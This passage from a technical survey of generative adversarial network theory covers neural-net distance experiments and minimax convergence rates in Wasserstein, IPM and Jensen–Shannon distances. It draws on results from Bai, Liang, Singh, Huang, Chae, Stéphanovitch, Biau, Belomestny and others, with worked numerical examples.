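Bai and colleagues tested whether the neural-net distance follows stronger measures in problems small enough to compute both. They trained Wasserstein GANs on a circle and a spiral in the plane, with ordinary ReLU networks of two hidden layers of 50 units as both generator and discriminator. To measure the neural-net distance, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. This distance and the Wasserstein distance were both large at iteration 500, and they moved together as training continued. By iteration 10,000 the generator was very close to the data. The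 theorems do not cover these two distributions, so the result suggests that the relationship between the distances holds more widely.

Another experiment used an invertible two-layer generator in 10 dimensions, for which one can compute KL. The data came from a network of the same kind with random weights, so the generator could in principle match the data distribution exactly. Across six random starts, KL began at around 10 to 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. A gradient penalty improved both KL and the neural-net distance. The training loss tracked KL much less closely than the distance measured by a fresh discriminator did.

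To remove the effects of training, they also compared pairs of generators whose weights differed by small random changes. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between the neural-net distance and the sum of the two KL divergences was 0.73 with the specially designed discriminator and 0.75 with an ordinary fully connected one. A correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation, so the distance gives only a rough estimate of KL. The result for the ordinary network matters more in practice because it suggests that a discriminator need not copy the construction in the proof as long as it can approximate the log-density ratio.

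Based on this evidence, Bai and colleagues conjectured that GANs trained on real images produce low diversity because of poor optimisation, not because of too few training samples or too weak a discriminator. This fits Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that a freshly trained discriminator could separate a DCGAN's images from real ones. But the conjecture is based on experiments in at most 10 dimensions, with data that the generators could match exactly or very closely, and real images may be much harder to match.

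### The price of the guarantees

All these theorems assume that $P$ belongs to the generator class. Researchers can design the discriminator to suit the generator, but they can't ensure that the data meet this assumption. Bai and colleagues note that the approach extends to data outside the class if the discriminators can still approximate $\log(p/q)$ for the true $p$. For photographs, $p$ is unknown, so researchers can't check this condition directly.

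The generators must also be either invertible, with as many noise inputs as data dimensions, or injective and smooth. Ordinary GANs have no such constraint, and a ReLU layer can map many inputs to the same output. Some restriction is unavoidable, since unrestricted generators can probably compute pseudorandom functions that no efficient discriminator can detect. But these assumptions are much stronger than that argument requires.

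There is some evidence that real images violate these assumptions. Earlier work on Flow-GAN, which uses invertible generators, found that adversarial training on real images made KL much worse. Bai and colleagues inferred that an invertible network cannot generate real data, because otherwise successful training would have reduced KL. This inference assumes that training made the neural-net distance small. If optimisation is as poor on real images as they conjecture, it may not have, and the rise in KL would not be evidence about whether the data fit the generator class.

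## Convergence rates in Wasserstein and related distances, 2017 to 2026

The theorems of Bai and colleagues apply only if the generator can produce the population distribution $P$ exactly. Another line of work, which began in 2017, makes the milder assumption that $P$ has a density of a given smoothness. Researchers choose the evaluation distance in advance and study how quickly the error in that distance can shrink as the sample size $n$ grows. This distance need not be the one that the discriminator computes, so a good rate is a result about learning the distribution itself.

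### The minimax rate

Liang (2021), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, posed the question in this form in a first draft of 2017. (The co-author of Ji and Liang is a different Liang.) Let $P$ have a density on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions with smoothness $\beta$, meaning roughly that its derivatives up to order $\beta$ are not too large. Let $d_\gamma$ be the IPM over test functions of smoothness $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$ this is the Wasserstein-1 distance up to a constant factor, and with $\gamma=0$ it is total variation. Then

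$$\inf_{\tilde Q}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathbb E\big[d_\gamma(P,\tilde Q)\big]\ \asymp\ \max\Big\{n^{-\frac{\beta+\gamma}{2\beta+d}},\ n^{-\frac12}\Big\},$$

where $\tilde Q$ stands for any method of estimating $P$ from $n$ samples, and $\asymp$ hides constants and logarithms. The supremum picks the density on which a method does worst, and the infimum picks the method whose worst case is least bad. No GAN can therefore beat this rate on every density in the class, and neither can anything else.

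Papers in this area use the same letters for different quantities. Liang writes $\alpha$ for the smoothness of the density and $\beta$ for that of the test functions, while others write $t$ and $s$. The formulas below use $\beta$ for the density and $\gamma$ for the test functions.

Liang's draft proved that no method can converge faster, but it guaranteed only the slower rate $n^{-(\beta+\gamma)/(2(\beta+\gamma)+d)}$ for the method it analysed. In 2018 Singh, Uppal and colleagues closed the gap in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses* with a better analysis of the same kind of method. Their general lower bound requires $\beta\ge d/2$, as they point out, but the theorem in Liang's final version does not.

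### Where the exponent comes from

Singh and colleagues estimate the density of $P$ by smoothing the sample. The density can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The coefficient of each wave is an average over $P$, so $n$ samples estimate it to within about $1/\sqrt n$. The estimator keeps the waves up to some frequency $\zeta$ and drops the rest, so it has one error from estimating the coefficients it keeps and another from the waves it drops.

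An estimator that keeps only waves of frequency up to $\zeta$ has two errors. The first is the sampling error in the waves it keeps, of which there are about $\zeta^d$. A test function of smoothness $\gamma$ can contain a wave of frequency $k$ only with an amplitude of about $k^{-\gamma}$, so errors at high frequencies count for less. If $\gamma<d/2$, the total is of order $n^{-1/2}\zeta^{d/2-\gamma}$. The second error comes from the waves it drops. A density of smoothness $\beta$ contains little of them, as do the test functions, so this error is of order $\zeta^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. The two errors are equal at $\zeta=n^{1/(2\beta+d)}$, which gives the minimax rate $n^{-(\beta+\gamma)/(2\beta+d)}$.

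If $\gamma>d/2$, the total sampling error across all the waves is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the rate no longer depends on dimension. This threshold does not depend on how smooth the density is. The best cutoff $\zeta$ doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so one estimator is optimal for all these distances. Singh and colleagues also showed that cross-validation can choose the cutoff when $\beta$ is unknown.

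Two distributions are easier to match on smoother test functions, as in the previous section's example, where the density of $P$ ripples around a uniform $Q$. With ten ripples, the largest difference in mean between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.64 for test functions with values between $-1$ and 1, 0.01 for 1-Lipschitz functions, and 0.00025 for functions whose second derivative is at most 1. A smoother function changes little over each ripple, so the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A faster rate for a larger $\gamma$ therefore comes with a weaker conclusion about $Q$.

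For $\beta=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $d=10$, the rate is $n^{-2/12}=n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes $2^6=64$ times as much data. The raw empirical distribution, which ignores the smoothness of the density, has a rate of about $n^{-1/10}$ and needs about 1,000 times as much. Liang's 2017 bound would have given $n^{-1/7}$, or 128 times. The table gives the multiple of data needed to halve the error for other cases in ten dimensions.

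| Test functions | No smoothness, $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ (total variation) | no convergence | 4,096 | 23 |
| $\gamma=1$ (Wasserstein) | 1,024 | 64 | 12 |
| $\gamma=2$ | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| $\gamma=5$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Smoothness alone does not help with photographs, because in 3,072 dimensions with $\beta=\gamma=1$ the rate is $n^{-1/1537}$. To reach even $n^{-1/4}$ in Wasserstein distance, the density would have to be smooth to order 1,534. As Liang puts it, the two smoothness orders together must be proportional to the dimension.

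Liang also cites a follow-up result that, when $\gamma<d/2$, estimating $d_\gamma$ between two distributions from samples is as hard as learning a distribution in $d_\gamma$, up to a logarithmic factor. By contrast, Ji and Liang showed that the neural-net distance can be estimated from $m$ samples with an error of order $m^{-1/2}$. So in high dimension, a researcher needs many samples to check whether a GAN is close to $P$ in Wasserstein distance by estimating that distance.

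### Replacing ideal discriminators with networks

The estimators behind these theorems smooth the sample first and use every function of smoothness $\gamma$ as a discriminator, a class no one can search, so they are not GANs. Uppal and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to Besov classes, which include densities that are smooth in most places and irregular in a few. Chen and colleagues (2020) used ReLU networks for both the generator and the discriminator, but their rate in the worked case is only $n^{-1/12}$.

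Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions*, improved on this with a bound that separates the sources of error. (Their first author is not the Huang of the R3GAN paper.) Let $\mathcal F$ be the discriminators, let $\mathcal G$ be the distributions that the generator can produce, and let $Q$ be the learned distribution. Then

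$$d_\gamma(P,Q)\le\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\mathcal E+\inf_{Q'\in\mathcal G}d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,Q')+\min\{d_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P),d_\gamma(P,\hat P)\}+2\,d_{\mathcal F\circ\mathcal G}(\nu,\hat\nu_m).$$

The argument starts from the triangle inequality, $d_\gamma(P,Q)\le d_\gamma(P,\hat P)+d_\gamma(\hat P,Q)$. If every test function is within $\mathcal E$ of some discriminator, replacing each test function in the last distance with its closest discriminator adds at most $2\mathcal E$, because the function appears in two averages. This is the discriminator's approximation error. The remaining term is the neural-net distance from $\hat P$ to $Q$, which training has brought to within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the smallest value the generator class allows, the generator's approximation error.

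The other two terms come from sampling. The first is the error from the training data, which is the smaller of $d_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P)$ and $d_\gamma(P,\hat P)$ because one can replace the test functions with discriminators either before or after bringing in $\hat P$. The last term arises because training uses only $m$ draws $\hat\nu_m$ from the noise distribution $\nu$. It is the largest error this causes in the average of any discriminator applied to any generator's output, and it counts twice, once for the generator that training selects and once for the best available one.

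The main theorem requires network sizes for which no error term exceeds $d_\gamma(P,\hat P)$, which bounds the sampling error and is of order $n^{-\gamma/d}$ when $\gamma<d/2$. The squared width of the generator times its depth must be of order $n$. For the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, the generator would need about four billion weights under the condition in the proof. The discriminator's width times its depth is of order $\sqrt n\log^2 n$, so at a fixed depth it has more weights than there are training samples. The bound of Arora and colleagues would be trivial for such a discriminator, but here $d_\gamma(P,\hat P)$ bounds the sampling error however large the discriminator is. The number of noise draws $m$ must grow faster than $n^2$.

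This theorem covers any distribution on the cube, with or without a density, and its rate is the best possible at that level of generality. But the generator is large enough to reproduce the training set, which makes its approximation error zero. Huang and colleagues note that the proof shows the GAN converges no more slowly than the empirical distribution does, so a GAN that memorised its training set would satisfy the theorem. In Wasserstein distance the rate is $n^{-1/d}$, the same slow convergence that Arora and colleagues' Lemma 1 describes.

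For the same reason, this GAN can't benefit from a smooth density. Huang and colleagues therefore also analysed a GAN that trains on a smoothed version of the sample, like that of Singh and colleagues, and showed that it attains the minimax rate. In the worked case, however, the generator they construct has on the order of $n^{18}$ weights. The smoothed sample is also already an optimal estimate of $P$ before training, so the GAN adds only an easy way to draw new samples.

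### Low intrinsic dimension

If images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, the relevant $d$ could be much smaller. Huang and colleagues measured this smaller dimension with the Minkowski dimension $d^*$, which describes how the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. If $P$ lies on a set of dimension $d^*$, their GAN converges at a rate of $n^{-\gamma/d^*}$ up to logarithmic factors, so the exponent doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

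The required network size still depends on the ambient dimension $d$. The discriminator's width times its depth must be of order $n^{d/(2d^*)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d^*$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For images with 3,072 dimensions and an intrinsic dimension of 30, that is about $n^{51}$, which for 60,000 images is a number with more than 240 digits. Even with a network that large, the rate in Wasserstein distance is $n^{-1/30}$, so halving the error takes about a billion times as much data.

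The data must also lie very close to the surface. If each sample has independent noise of total variance $V$, the bound for $\gamma=1$ grows by $2\sqrt V$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives $V\approx0.31$ in 3,072 dimensions and adds about 1.1 to the bound. The test functions take values between $-1$ and 1, so the distance can never exceed 2, and the guarantee is almost uninformative. Huang and colleagues accept that the result is useful only when the noise is negligible.

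Singh and colleagues had already identified the harder problem in 2018, which was to benefit from a smooth density and a low intrinsic dimension at once. They suggested that images probably have both.

### Discriminators built from the generators

Chae (2022), in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions*, took a step towards this by changing the discriminators. Chae noticed that the generator and discriminator have similar architectures in the most successful GANs, whereas earlier theorists chose the discriminator to suit the evaluation distance, regardless of the generator.

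In this model, a true generator maps $d$-dimensional noise to data in a higher-dimensional space, and each sample then receives Gaussian noise with small standard deviation $\sigma$. The true generator's smoothness is usually written $\beta+1$. By a known result on optimal transport, a map of that smoothness corresponds to a density of smoothness $\beta$.

Using all 1-Lipschitz functions as discriminators gives a very large sampling error, but the discriminators only have to tell apart distributions that can occur during training. Chae therefore keeps only the 1-Lipschitz function that best separates each pair of distributions the generators can produce. On those pairs, the distance defined by this class, which replaces the neural-net distance and uses no neural net, equals the Wasserstein distance. The class is only about as complex as the set of pairs of generators. Bai and colleagues also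 matched discriminators to generators, but they built theirs from log densities, which do not exist when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

The resulting error in Wasserstein distance is, up to logarithms,

$$n^{-\frac{\beta+1}{2\beta+2+d}}+\sigma+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

For $\beta=1$ and $d=10$ the exponent is 1/7, so halving the error bound takes 128 times as much data. The best guarantee from Chae and others for likelihood-based training in a similar model has an exponent of 1/12, which means 4,096 times as much data. Chae suggests this difference may explain why GANs often did better in practice, though the comparison is between two upper bounds. Chae also proved that no method can converge faster than $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}$, which again gives an exponent of 1/6, and conjectured that this rate is attainable.

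These discriminators are not neural networks, and nobody can compute them. Chae left open whether networks can replace them under Wasserstein distance. The question does not arise under neural-net distance, because the same network can serve as the discriminator and define the distance used for evaluation. A discriminator with $s$ nonzero weights then gives a sampling error of about $\sqrt{s/n}$, whatever the dimension.

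### A Wasserstein GAN that attains the minimax rate

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, reached the optimal exponent with an ordinary Wasserstein GAN objective. The data come from a smooth map $g^*$ that sends uniform noise on a $d$-dimensional torus (a cube whose opposite faces are joined) into a space of higher dimension. They proved that a GAN trained on the raw sample has an error of

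$$n^{-\frac{\beta+\gamma}{2\beta+d}}$$

up to logarithms, and never better than $n^{-1/2}$. Here $d$ is the dimension of the noise, and the number of pixels affects only the constants.

Their most general version of the theorem requires discriminators of Chae's kind. A second version uses networks that one can compute, but adds two conditions on $g^*$. The map must send the torus to a surface without corners or self-intersections, and it must stretch every direction by at least a fixed positive factor, which keeps the density on the surface from becoming too large. The derivatives of $g^*$ are also bounded, which limits the stretching and keeps the density away from zero.

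Under these conditions, weak discriminators are enough. If the learned generator also satisfies them and is already fairly close to $g^*$ in the weak distance $d_{\beta+1}$, then, up to logarithms,

$$d_\gamma(P,Q)\ \lesssim\ d_{\beta+1}(P,Q)^{\frac{\beta+\gamma}{2\beta+1}}.$$

The GAN trains against very smooth test functions, for which learning is fast, and the inequality converts the resulting error rate into a rate in Wasserstein distance. In the worked case, the error in $d_2$ shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, and the inequality's exponent of 2/3 turns this into $n^{-1/6}$ for the Wasserstein distance.

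A small neural-net distance is better evidence that a GAN has learned the distribution when smooth generators produce both the data and the model's samples. For arbitrary distributions, Zhang and colleagues could bound a stronger distance only by the neural-net distance raised to the power $2/(d+3)$, where $d$ is the dimension. Ignoring constants, a neural-net distance of 0.001 in ten dimensions then guarantees only that the stronger distance is at most about 0.35. With smooth generators, the same neural-net distance guarantees a bound of 0.01, and the exponent is at least 1/2 in every dimension.

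Stéphanovitch and colleagues also found that smoothing the sample first is unnecessary. A small class of discriminators can hardly distinguish a smooth distribution from a large finite sample of it, so copying individual training points does little to improve the GAN's objective. Arora and colleagues had treated this limitation as a defect because it lets a generator with small support go undetected. Stéphanovitch and colleagues' generators are smooth by construction, which prevents this.

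The four results compare as follows in the worked case, with $\beta=\gamma=1$. Here $d=10$ is the data dimension for Huang and colleagues and the noise dimension for the other two.

| Result | Data needed to halve the error | Size of the generator, up to logarithms | Can one compute the discriminators? | Assumption about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, raw sample | 1,024 times | $n$ | yes | within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the minimum |
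| Huang and colleagues, smoothed sample | 64 times | $n^{18}$ | yes | within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the minimum |
| Chae | 128 times | $n^{0.71}$ | no | within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the minimum |
| Stéphanovitch and colleagues | 64 times | $n^{0.83}$ | yes, with the extra conditions | exact minimum |

Stéphanovitch and colleagues give Chae's rate as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which would mean 4,096 times instead of 128. They appear to have copied Chae's $\beta$, which is the smoothness of the generator, without converting it to their own notation. Their rate is still faster than Chae's, but by less than their comparison suggests.

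The conditions on $g^*$ exclude some cases that matter for diversity. The image of a torus under a continuous map is connected, so the theorem does not cover data that fall into separate clusters. Requiring a density bounded away from zero also excludes data with almost empty regions. The "exact minimum" is a strong assumption too, because the generator must globally minimise the training loss, with the discriminator fully optimised for every candidate generator. Allowing an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, as in the other results, relaxes only the requirement on the generator. In Arjovsky and Bottou's 2017 experiment, a freshly trained discriminator easily distinguished a trained generator's samples from real data, which suggests that the requirement on the discriminator often fails.

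### Unknown manifolds

Stéphanovitch (2025), in *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold*, removed the torus assumption. The data may lie on any smooth closed surface of dimension $d$, such as a sphere, and the definition does not require the surface to be in one piece. The density must still be bounded away from zero. Some of these surfaces cannot be covered by a single smooth map from a simple noise distribution, so the model learns a map and a weight for each of several patches. A sampler picks a patch according to the weights and pushes Gaussian noise through that patch's map.

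The method finds the patches by combining adversarial training with a geometric technique for reconstructing a smooth surface from a cloud of points. The estimator reaches the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in the weak distance with $\gamma=d/2$, and an inequality like the one above then shows that the same estimator attains the minimax rate for every $\gamma\ge1$. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method matched or outperformed a Wasserstein GAN and a diffusion model.

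Stéphanovitch cites two 2024 proofs that diffusion models, like GANs, attain optimal rates on manifolds, one for Wasserstein distance and the other for IPMs over smooth functions. The diffusion models in those proofs require training separate networks whose number grows with $\log n$, so they too differ from the models practitioners train.

### Conditional and causal GANs

Tamano and Imaizumi (2026), in *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning*, extended the theory to distributions that depend on an input, such as the distribution of outcomes for patients of a given age under a given treatment. Their loss is the Wasserstein distance between the true and generated outcome distributions for each combination of treatment and patient characteristics, averaged over those combinations.

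The ordinary Wasserstein distance on states and outcomes together can be small even when the generator makes serious errors. Suppose two equally common states lie a distance 0.01 apart, with outcome 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the generator swaps the outcomes. Averaged over states, the distance between the true and generated outcomes is 1, but the joint distance is only 0.01, because moving mass between the neighbouring states corrects the error.

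With a fixed number of states, the rate is the one Stéphanovitch and colleagues proved for a single distribution, but continuous characteristics slow it down. If the single-state exponent is $a$, and the outcome distribution changes in proportion to each of $k$ characteristics, the exponent becomes $1/(1/a+k)$. In the worked case, $a=1/6$. Two characteristics lower the exponent to 1/8, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. With 25, it falls to 1/31, and halving the error takes about two billion times as much. Tamano and Imaizumi proved that no method can do better in this setting. Their upper bound holds for a separate generator in each small region of states. For a single shared network, the theorem assumes an extra condition.

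GANICE had mixed results on three data sets. It had the lowest distributional error on gene-expression data with simulated drug doses (0.378, against 0.401 for the best alternative) and on a job-training study (0.209 against 0.293). On simulated outcomes for infants described by 25 characteristics, a method based on random forests had a lower error than GANICE (0.203 against 0.286).

In *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (October 2026), Park, Moon and Kim studied what any conditional generator could achieve. Their exponent for the worked case with two characteristics is also 1/8. They made no assumptions about how the characteristics are distributed and allowed the density of the outcomes to be zero in places. The result sets a limit for GANs but does not show that a GAN attains it. They also considered a stricter measure, a high power of the Wasserstein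 error, which gives large errors more weight. An extra term of order $1/n$ can then dominate, because a kind of input with probability $1/n$ is missing from the sample about 37% of the time, and no method can learn its outcomes when it is missing.

### What the bounds assume about training

The November 2026 review by Jiao and colleagues divides the error of a trained network into approximation, sampling and optimisation error. For regression, it includes theorems that bound all three for a specially structured network trained by projected gradient descent. For GANs, it presents the main theorem of Huang and colleagues, which bounds approximation and sampling error and assumes that training finds the minimum. An inexact minimum adds a term $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the bound, but the theorem gives no estimate of its size.

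The review also describes a version that limits the size of the discriminator's weights instead of their number, so the discriminator can be arbitrarily wide. The rate is still $n^{-\gamma/d}$ for $\gamma<d/2$. This version is closer to practice, since modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, but it still assumes a near-minimal training loss. Jiao and colleagues list analyzing specific training algorithms in such applications as an open problem.

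## Convergence rates in Jensen–Shannon divergence, 2018 to 2025

The rates above are for GANs whose loss approximates a Wasserstein distance or a similar metric. The original GAN instead uses a logarithmic loss, which measures the JS divergence between the population distribution $P$ and the learned distribution $Q$ when the discriminator is unrestricted. From 2018 on, several groups studied how close $Q$ gets to $P$ in JS divergence when both networks have limited size and the training set has $n$ samples.

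A guarantee of small JS divergence would rule out severe mode collapse. If the generator never produces a part of the data with total probability $\rho$, the JS divergence is at least $0.34\rho$. A JS divergence of 0.01 therefore means that the generator omits at most about 3% of the data. A neural-net distance of 0.01 does not by itself limit how much of the data the generator omits.

### Bounds with a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$

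Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues (2021), in *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks*, credit Liang with the first bound of this type. Liang's theorem covers a variant of the original GAN in which the discriminator outputs a number between $-B$ and $B$, and the loss is the difference between its mean outputs on real and generated samples. The theorem bounds a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, which is never smaller than JS, by three terms.

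The first term measures how well the discriminators can represent the log-density ratio. Zhang and colleagues showed that the sum of the KL divergences is the difference between this function's means under $P$ and $Q$. If some discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of the function everywhere, using it instead changes the difference by at most $2\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon/2$ after dividing by four. The theorem takes the worst case over every distribution the generator can produce.

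The second term measures how close the best available generator comes to $P$. It is $B/(4\sqrt2)$ times the square root of the largest value of $|\log(q/p)|$, and the square root makes it very loose. If the best generator's density is within 1% of the true density everywhere, this term is about $0.018B$, although the JS divergence is only about 0.00001. The third term, the sampling error, is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ times the square root of the discriminator's complexity, provided training uses many more generated samples than real ones.

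The first term is a worst case over generators, so a larger generator class can make the bound worse by adding distributions that differ from $P$ in ways no available discriminator can detect. Liang concludes that one has to choose the generator and discriminator architectures together, and gives an example in which both approximation terms vanish. The data come from a network with $L$ layers of width $d$, invertible weight matrices and leaky ReLU activations, the generator has the same form, and the discriminator is a matching network with $L+2$ layers. The squared total variation distance is then of order $\sqrt{d^2L^2\log(dL)\log n/n}$. With $d=10$ and $L=3$, and ignoring constants, reducing the squared distance to 0.1 takes about 4.7 million samples.

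Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, analysed the original logarithmic loss. They did not assume that the generator can reproduce $P$, since they considered that assumption unrealistic for the complex data on which people use GANs. They compared the trained generator with $Q^*$, the distribution with the smallest JS divergence to $P$ among those that the generator can produce. Suppose that for every generator the ideal discriminator $p/(p+q)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some available discriminator at every point. Then, under regularity conditions on both networks,

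$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)-\mathrm{JS}(P,Q^*)=O\!\left(\varepsilon^2+\frac1{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The discriminator's error enters as $\varepsilon^2$, so a discriminator that is off by 0.1 everywhere adds about 0.01, up to a constant. This term does not shrink with more data. Biau and colleagues also proved that, as $n$ grows, the trained weights converge to those of the generator that scores best against the restricted discriminators, if that optimum is unique, though this generator may differ from $Q^*$.

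They illustrated the theorem by learning a one-dimensional logistic distribution from 100,000 samples, with discriminators of two to five layers. The average JS divergence over 30 runs fell as the discriminator got deeper. With so much data for such a simple problem, the sampling error is negligible, so the experiment tests only the $\varepsilon^2$ term.

The constant in the $1/\sqrt n$ sampling error of Biau and colleagues depends on the number of weights. Belomestny and colleagues restate this error as order $\sqrt{(d_G+d_D)/n}$, where $d_G$ and $d_D$ are the numbers of weights in the generator and discriminator. For two million weights in total and 200,000 images, this expression is about 3.2, more than four times the largest possible JS divergence. Reducing it to 0.001 would take $2\times10^{12}$ images.

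### An oracle inequality with a smaller sampling error

The main result of Belomestny and colleagues is an oracle inequality, which bounds an estimator's error by the best error possible within its model class plus a sampling term. It uses two approximation errors. The generator error $\Delta_G$ is the smallest JS divergence to $P$ that any available generator achieves:

$$\Delta_G=\min_{Q'\in\mathcal G}\mathrm{JS}(P,Q').$$

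To define the discriminator error, let $L(Q',D)$ be half of the 2014 objective on the population distributions. If $D$ could be any function, its maximum would be $\mathrm{JS}(P,Q')-\log2$. The discriminator error $\Delta_D$ is the largest amount by which the available discriminators fall short of that maximum:

$$\Delta_D=\max_{Q'\in\mathcal G}\ \min_{D\in\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{JS}(P,Q')-\log2-L(Q',D)\big].$$

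In the earlier example, the data are at $-1$ and $+1$, the generator always outputs 0, and a logistic discriminator can do no better than guess. Its shortfall is $\log2$, the largest possible, so $\Delta_D$ is very large for any generator class that contains such a distribution.

Suppose that all weights lie between $-1$ and 1, that the discriminators' outputs stay between two constants $D_{\min}>0$ and $D_{\max}<1$, and that the networks and the generated densities are Lipschitz in the weights. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

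$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)\le\Delta_G+\Delta_D+C\left(\sqrt{(\Delta_G+\Delta_D)\,r_n}+r_n\right),\qquad r_n=\frac{(d_G+d_D)\log(An)+\log(8/\delta)}{n},$$

where $C$ depends only on $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$, and $A$ on the Lipschitz constants.

If the approximation errors stay constant as $n$ grows, the square-root term dominates and the sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as in the earlier bounds. If they go to zero, the sampling error falls to $r_n$, which is of order $1/n$ up to a logarithm. In the table, $r_n=0.01$ and constants are ignored.

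| $\Delta_G+\Delta_D$ | Sampling error, Belomestny and colleagues | Sampling error, Biau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

With two million weights and negligible approximation errors, reducing the sampling error to 0.001 takes about $5\times10^{10}$ samples, including the logarithmic factor. This is about 40 times fewer than under the older bound, but still far more than any data set of the time contained.

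Belomestny and colleagues also give a shorter bound, in which $\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)-\Delta_G$ is of order $\varepsilon^2+(d_G+d_D)/n$. It omits the part of the square-root term that contains $\Delta_G$, so it follows from the theorem only when $\Delta_G$ is also small.

### Why the error shrinks near the solution

The improvement comes from the shape of the logarithmic loss. Write $D^*=p/(p+q)$ for the ideal discriminator. Replacing it with another discriminator $D$ lowers the objective by

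$$L(Q,D^*)-L(Q,D)=\frac12\int(p+q)\left[D^*\log\frac{D^*}{D}+(1-D^*)\log\frac{1-D^*}{1-D}\right]dx.$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability $D^*$ of heads and the other with probability $D$. It is at least $2(D^*-D)^2$ and at most $(D^*-D)^2/(D(1-D))$, so the loss gap is quadratic in the discriminator's error, up to a constant that depends on how close $D$ comes to 0 or 1. For example, if $P=Q$, the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. A discriminator that outputs 0.6 has a loss gap of 0.0204, and one that outputs 0.51 has a gap of 0.0002. This quadratic dependence produces the $\varepsilon^2$ in the bound of Biau and colleagues and makes $\Delta_D$ fall quickly as the discriminators improve.

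The sampling error shrinks for a related reason. The training loss averages $\log D$ over real samples and $\log(1-D)$ over generated ones. If $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, each of these terms equals $-\log 2$, so the loss on any sample equals the population loss. If $D$ is near 1/2, the terms vary little. For example, if $D$ outputs 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, the terms have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and an average over 10,000 of them is off by about 0.002. With outputs of 0.49 and 0.51, the error is ten times smaller.

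Belomestny and colleagues make this precise by showing that the variance of the terms is at most a constant times the sum of $\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)$ and the loss gap of $D$. A covering argument, like the one in Arora and colleagues' theorem on neural-net distance, extends the resulting bound to all pairs of networks at once, which introduces the factor $(d_G+d_D)\log n$.

To see how a rate of $1/n$ follows, suppose that both approximation errors are zero, and write $x$ for the JS divergence of the trained generator. Training prefers this generator to a perfect one only if sampling error makes up for the difference $x$. Since the sampling error is itself about $\sqrt{x\,r_n}+r_n$, we have

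$$x\le\sqrt{x\,r_n}+r_n,$$

which is possible only if $x\le2.7\,r_n$. Biau and colleagues instead bounded the sampling error by its largest value over all pairs of networks, including pairs far from the solution, and that value is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

### The minimax rate

The oracle inequality becomes a convergence rate once we know how fast $\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_D$ shrink as the networks grow. Belomestny and colleagues assume that the data are $g^*(Y)$, where $Y$ is uniform on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions and $g^*$ is an invertible map from the cube to itself. The map has smoothness $\beta+1$ with $\beta>2$, and no direction is stretched or shrunk by more than a factor $\Lambda$. The density of the data is then

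$$p(x)=\frac{1}{|\det\nabla g^*(y)|},\qquad y=(g^*)^{-1}(x),$$

which has smoothness $\beta$ because it depends on the first derivatives of $g^*$.

For the generated density to be accurate, the generator must match the derivatives of $g^*$ as well as its values. A ReLU generator has piecewise constant derivatives, so Belomestny and colleagues use the activation $\max(x,0)^2$ (ReQU), which has a continuous derivative. Their earlier work shows that a ReQU network with about $K^d$ nonzero weights can match the values and first derivatives with error of order $K^{-\beta}$. JS is quadratic in small differences between densities, so $\Delta_G$ is of order $K^{-2\beta}$. A similar argument gives the same order for $\Delta_D$.

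The sampling term is of order $K^d\log n/n$. It equals the approximation errors at $K=(n/\log n)^{1/(2\beta+d)}$, and this choice gives

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{n}{\log n}\Big)^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\tfrac1n\log\tfrac1\delta\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Belomestny and colleagues also proved that no method of estimating $P$ from $n$ samples has a worst-case expected JS divergence below order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The original GAN is therefore optimal for this class of densities, up to logarithms, if training finds the exact solution.

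The lower bound comes from densities that differ from the uniform density only by small ripples. If we divide the cube into cells of width $h$, a density of smoothness $\beta$ can have a ripple of height about $h^\beta$ in each cell. Detecting a ripple of that height takes about $h^{-2\beta}$ samples, and a cell contains about $nh^d$, so the ripples are undetectable if $h$ is below about $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. An estimator that cannot determine which ripples are present has a JS error of order $h^{2\beta}$, which at this threshold is the stated rate.

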